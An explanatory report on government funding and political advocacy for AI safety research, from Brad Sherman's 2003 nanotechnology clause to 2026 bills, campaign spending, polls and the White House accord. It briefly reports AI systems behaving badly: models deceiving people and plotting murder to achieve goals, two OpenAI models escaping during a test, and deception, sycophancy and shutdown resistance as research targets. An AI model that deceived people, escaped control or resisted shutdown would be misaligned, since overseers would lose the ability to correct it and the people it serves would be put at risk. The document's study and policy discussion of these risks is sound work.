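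Refusing to fund anything with two uses would rule out much of the most useful safety research, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more valuable. A better test is how much the work would help safety compared with how much it would speed up capability, and whether a company would have done it anyway. Protecting a model's files from thieves does well on this test, while making a model better at long tasks so that it can one day do safety research does badly.

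Some capability work looks like safety work because of how researchers measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with a general capability score based on standard tests. Scores on many of the safety tests, including a widely used test of truthfulness, closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, raise its "safety" score, and claim progress without doing any safety research.

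A funder can correct for this by comparing a model's safety score with those of similarly capable models. If a project raises a model's score from 60 to 75, but models that capable usually score 73, the funder should credit the project with about two points. This works only with enough comparable models. It can also understate progress, because greater ability sometimes makes a model safer, for example by helping it understand an instruction that a weaker model would misread.

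### What the money could buy

O'Brien and colleagues' survey of 53 researchers is the most detailed guide to what a modest safety budget might achieve. Because the top three areas had so few ratings, the table uses three lower-ranked areas that more people assessed. It compares them with three that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. Both scores are out of five.

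| Research area | Importance | Likely progress with $10 million | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed or that models hide | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Better methods for testing AI | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14 to 15 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6 to 7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
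| Stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve measuring, detecting or monitoring harm, and respondents disagreed most about work on building safety mechanisms. Small grants may therefore be better for revealing problems than for solving them. A test for deception reduces risk only if someone delays or repairs a model that fails, and a research agency usually cannot make a company do either. The security areas probably need larger and longer programmes, so $10 million is a poor guide to what they require.

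The respondents forecast the results of future grants, and nobody has yet checked the forecasts against what grants achieved. Of the 43 who described their backgrounds, 84% worked in machine learning or computing and only one worked mainly for a government. Five of the 31 who favoured preparing for dangerous abilities commented that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. More funding might help with that, though the shortage of experienced researchers would limit how much.

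AI itself may ease the shortage. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. AI agents working as researchers reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is direct evidence that spending on computing power can buy safety results for faults that someone has already defined and can measure. The methods may not work as well on the largest models or on faults that a model conceals.

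Choosing what to study is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do as well as the model a few times in a hundred. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

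The human figure should also worry a public funder, because it implies that one competent reviewer would disagree with the experts on almost a quarter of such choices. If three reviewers each agreed with the experts 77% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would agree about 87% of the time. Under the same assumptions, three AI reviewers who each agreed 60% of the time would reach only 65%. Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Agreement with the experts also does not prove that the chosen project would succeed.

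A government could therefore fund different kinds of safety research in different ways. It could pay for results on measurable faults, using tests that applicants have never seen and that adjust for the model's general ability. This would be a safer second prize than Naudé and Dimitri's, because a team could win it without building a more powerful AI. For open-ended questions, such as how to recognise a danger nobody has met before, the government would still need panels of human experts and would do well to back several rival approaches. It could also buy computing power for AI agents that do safety research, but the same agents can work on capability, so the grant would have to restrict what they do and let the agency inspect their work.

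## What has political advocacy for AI safety achieved?

Governments seldom pay for research on distant dangers unless somebody presses them to. In 2003, a congressman who feared superhuman AI got it mentioned in the nanotechnology law, but he could not get money reserved to study it. AI safety advocates have since become far more numerous and better funded. They have won attention, new institutes and some rules, but only small research budgets.

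### The 2003 clause on superhuman AI

The House science committee finished work on its nanotechnology bill on 1 May 2003. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), the committee accepted an amendment from Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, clarifying that research on societal and ethical concerns included the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". It rejected his proposal to spend 5% of the government's nanotechnology research budget on these concerns, after members argued over whether Congress should set an amount at all.

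Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, had joined Sherman in asking for the 5%. Their precedent was the Human Genome Project. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) shows that they had different dangers in mind. Sherman pointed out that Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons only six years before the United States used them, and he thought scientists owed the public more notice this time. Bell, whose district included Vicki Colvin's nanotechnology centre at Rice University, was thinking of nearer dangers, the harms that people discover only after a technology has spread. Even together, they could not get enough votes.

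The bill would have authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $39 million a year. The wording about nonhuman intelligence required no spending, which probably helped it pass.

The wording had changed by the time President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* in December. The Act requires the nanotechnology programme to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". This covers only AI beyond human ability, and only where nanotechnology helps to build it. The earlier phrase, "nonhuman intelligence", could also have covered an engineered animal or an AI less capable than a person. The final clause also mentions enhancing human intelligence, another of Sherman's interests.

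The Act lists several ways to consider these concerns, including a research programme and public discussions. Agencies must report their spending on this work each year, and outside reviewers must judge whether the programme has done enough. But the Act reserves no money for it. The Act also requires a single spending figure for ethics, law, the environment and AI, so an agency could comply even if it spent everything on toxicology.

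Some money for social research followed. In 2005 the National Science Foundation set up two centres for nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, with about $11 million in total for the first five years. The Arizona centre studied human enhancement, among other subjects. Neither was an AI safety programme, and the published nanotechnology budgets do not list AI separately. In 2024 the whole category of "responsible development" received about half of what a 5% rule would have required.

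The clause also applied to the wrong programme, because federal AI research went through other programmes, which had no duty under the Act to consider superhuman machines. Nanotechnology has still contributed to today's AI, since the chips used to train it have nanoscale parts.

### Sherman's later requests

Sherman returned to the subject in *Engineered Intelligence*, a 2007 speech that he updated in 2013. He distinguished intelligence from "ambition", meaning an instinct to survive and a desire to change the world to do so. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build computers that were as useful as possible without becoming self-aware, or at least without becoming ambitious. He believed that by planning ahead, people could have supercomputers without creating a new intelligent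 species, and could then decide whether they wanted one.

In *Issues of the Day*, a speech on the House floor in April 2023, Sherman (2023) made a much larger request. He proposed using 10% of "all the money we spend on AI research" to monitor AI for self-awareness, will and ambition, and to prevent them. Researchers might also check whether an AI knew that they were monitoring it. His economic argument was that companies would try to make AI profitable and spend little on making it trustworthy. Ten percent of the president's 2026 request for AI research would be $280 million.

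By 2026 Rep. Sherman was asking for much less. His AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would authorise research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to look for signs that an AI is developing its own goals, and to prevent it. His office describes the spending as "a few million" (*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*), which is well under 1% of the federal AI research request. In a speech to graduates in June, he called the bill the most important legislation he would ever introduce (*Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). He described the research as a "small box" that would sit on top of the "big box" of AI and watch it.

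Sherman consulted Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. This is good evidence that advocates helped to shape the bill, though Congress has not yet passed it.

Some of Sherman's case for the bill is weak. His office says that "virtually no research" aims to stop AI from developing its own ambitions, but Britain and several AI companies fund such work. Self-awareness is also a poor target. A machine could resist being switched off without being self-aware, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Ambition, as Sherman defined it in 2007, is closer to what safety researchers test for. He told the graduates that the most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them", yet his office's page on the bill cites research in which AI models deceived people and plotted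 murder to achieve a goal.

The dates he gives have also changed. In 2005 he told an earlier class of graduates that a self-aware, superhuman computer was about three decades away. In 2023 he put the danger in the second half of the century, and in 2026 his office cited forecasts that AI would surpass people within a few years. With a fixed share of research spending, Congress would at least not have had to choose among these dates.

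On 18 June 2026 Sherman also drafted two amendments to the annual defence bill, neither of which would have authorised any money. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have stated, as a non-binding "sense of Congress", that the government should work with AI companies on research to control self-awareness, ambition and self-replication. A second amendment with the same title would have widened a definition in the bill to include AI that might escape human control, deceive people to reach its goals or avoid being shut down.

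Both amendments apparently failed before the House could debate them. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reported that the House Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor, allowed more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others. The floor list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* includes none under Sherman's name. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the defence bill was already stalled in the Senate when the House passed it in July.

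The same list shows that the House adopted AI amendments calling for a strategy to spread AI through the Pentagon, a review of how well data centres are protected from foreign spies, and voluntary security guidance for AI contractors. It also adopted a nonbinding statement about naming a warship the USS *Phoenix*, so an amendment did not need legal force to pass. Party does not explain much of Sherman's failure either, because dozens of the adopted amendments came from Democrats. He secured neither the language nor the funding he wanted, whereas in 2003 he had secured the language.

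### The early outsiders

Eight days after the committee accepted Sherman's words on nonhuman intelligence, Hibbard (2003), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute was making a fundamental error by ignoring politics. The Institute had predicted in its guidelines that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the best researchers, whom it considered the most likely to make AI friendly.

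Yudkowsky answered by asking for one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said this challenge had defeated every previous supporter of AI regulation. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that his own argument rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate AI. Yudkowsky then wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

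Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about regulation, because showing that something is dangerous does not show that a particular law would make it safer. But the Institute could not show that its own approach would make AI safer either, because nobody there could describe a friendly AI in enough detail to build one. Hibbard's question about trust was harder to dismiss than his case for regulation, since a small private group was proposing to make a decision for everybody.

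Hibbard continued to press for democratic control. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called for "a broad political movement" in favour of regulating the motives of intelligent machines. He argued that social equality depends on the rough equality of people's intelligence, and that machines could end both. Later that year, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) accepted that the Institute's newer theory was clearer but complained that it still discounted politics.

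In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his writings, Hibbard says the public must be "educated about and exercise collective, democratic control" over AI. He sent letters to newspapers, answered a White House request for views in 2016, and campaigned for companies to be open about what their AI is for. Most of this work concerns rules and public understanding, but it implies public spending, because a regulator would need inspectors who understood the technology and voters would need a source of information other than the companies selling AI.

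The Institute later became more favorable to Hibbard and to some of his views. It gave one of his papers a safety prize in 2012 and made him a research associate that December. By 2023, Yudkowsky was calling on governments to halt large training runs, and his co-author has since helped a congressman write a bill. Rapid progress at large companies is a more likely cause of the change in views than Hibbard's arguments, because it left the Institute with little hope of building a safe superintelligence first.

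Other early efforts had less visible effect. Singularity enthusiasts proposed a political action committee, an organisation that raises money to influence elections, but it had no visible effect on any race. In 2016 the writer Zoltan Istvan ran for president for the Transhumanist Party and toured the country in a bus shaped like a coffin. He campaigned mainly for more research on defeating ageing and death, though his platform also called for safeguards against dangerous technology. He did not get on the ballot in any state. The bus interested reporters, but there is no sign that the campaign changed any research budget.

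### Open letters and new institutes

Organised advocacy became much more effective once well-known scientists and company leaders joined it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave the charity $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. The letter and the grants came out of the same campaign, so the link between them is strong. But the money was private and did not commit any government to continue the work.

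The charity's next major letter, in March 2023, is best known for its request that laboratories pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which no leading company did. The letter also included a call for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". In May the Center for AI Safety, another charity, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made the concern much harder for ministers to dismiss.

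The best evidence that advocates affected public spending comes from Britain. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce whose first purpose was to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI. In June it chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning of a race to "God-like AI". He recruited safety researchers, and in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

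People who worried about AI probably did more to change what the money was for than to secure it. That is still an achievement, since the institute now has a yearly budget of £66 million. Ministers also had other motives, because ChatGPT had made AI a leading political subject and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to host the first world summit on AI safety.

In the United States, the effect of advocacy is harder to separate from other causes. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Biden had met scientists and company leaders who were worried about the technology. But Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also added to the president's worries.

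A president can easily change an institute that a predecessor created by executive action, as the Trump administration did when it dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. Congress has never authorised the institute, although a draft House bill in June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. That is ten times its current budget. One of the bill's sponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, argued for it by criticising "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

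Safety groups objected immediately when a House bill proposed overriding state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose it. If Congress offers a bigger federal testing budget in return for weaker state laws, advocates will have to decide which they value more.

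### Incidents and warnings in 2026

The timing of congressional action in 2026 depended more on events than on lobbying. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to keep the ability to slow it down or shut it off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped during a test, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

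The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which an event makes politicians willing to act, usually on ideas that others have already prepared. AI researchers had been discussing off switches for years before July. Advocates can therefore claim some credit for the bill's contents, but the incident better explains its timing.

In September, warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity shook members of Congress, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban superintelligence. According to his office, the bill would create an agency to monitor advanced AI and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The agency would need public money, though more for inspectors and enforcement than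 for research.

Some safety groups have chosen narrower goals that companies share. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode AI, another advocacy group, endorsed a bill to let developers exchange information about threats, such as a stolen model or a loss of control, without legal risk. Google and a software trade association also endorsed it, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Such a broad coalition may be able to pass a law, but its companies have little reason to demand a large budget for outside researchers who might criticise them.

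### Election money

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a group that favours light national rules for AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta committed another $65 million to state elections.

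The best-funded group on the other side was Public First, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic, itself an AI company, was the largest known donor to the campaign for AI regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026, about a sixth of what Leading the Future had already raised. Anthropic says it gave the money out of concern about safety, while critics suspect it wants rules that its rivals would find harder to meet, and both could be true.

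Democrats won the midterms, but that is little evidence of either group's influence because both supported candidates from both parties. The number of winners each group backed is also a poor measure, since political groups like to back favourites, who would often have won without their help. Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future, for instance, attacked a New York legislator, who had sponsored an AI safety law, for his past work for a company that supplied the immigration authorities. A voter who changed sides because of that advertisement was not expressing a view on AI safety.

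The campaign spending may influence politicians more than voters. A member of Congress who has seen a group spend millions against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a bill, and nobody can count the bills dropped for this reason. Research funding was hardly an issue. The two sides fought mainly over how strictly to regulate AI and whether states could do it, and a candidate could satisfy Public First without promising to fund research.

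### What the polls measure

Polls show strong public support for regulating AI. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The result is more convincing because respondents had to weigh rules against slower development, but the question combined safety with data security, and many people may have been thinking of their personal data.

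Later that year, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults specifically about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The institute campaigns for that position, so its wording deserves some caution, although the result is consistent with Gallup's.

Neither question mentions public spending, so advocates who cite the 80% figure as support for a larger safety budget are misusing it. A person can want strict rules and still expect companies to pay for all the research needed to meet them. Another person might oppose the rules but support grants, since grants do not stop anyone from building anything.

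Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. About 70% of those who answered chose "more" or "much more". This is the closest survey question to one about research budgets, but "society" includes companies and charities as well as governments, and respondents didn't have to say what should receive less. AI researchers could also gain from extra funding.

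A better poll would name an amount, the people who would pay it and another use for the money. Sherman's proposal of 10% of federal AI research funding would cost each American about 80 cents a year. Pollsters could ask half of a sample whether the government should spend that sum on AI safety, and the other half whether it should take the money from other AI research. The difference would show how much of the support depends on leaving out where the money would come from.

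### The White House accord

Advocates have got a version of the outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies that they had wanted for years. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

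Safety groups had long called for independent audits, so their ideas clearly reached the White House. It is less clear whether their pressure produced the agreement. The agreement came two months after the OpenAI incident and weeks after the warnings from Anthropic insiders, and the administration preferred a voluntary deal to regulation. The companies had reason to accept promises without penalties because Congress was discussing kill switches and prison sentences.

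The accord does not commit public funds to safety research. Only Congress can appropriate money, and the duties announced so far fall on the companies, which will pay for their own teams and auditors. The government will have some costs, such as staff to write standards and read reports. If the federal testing centre takes on that work, it will have to pay for it from its existing budget unless Congress provides more.

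Making companies pay for their own audits saves taxpayers money, but it gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. Accounting had the same problem, and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Fees on those companies provide most of the board's funding. A similar fee on AI developers could fund inspectors whom the developers cannot dismiss. Congress would have to pass a law to impose it, though, and a voluntary accord may make that seem less urgent.
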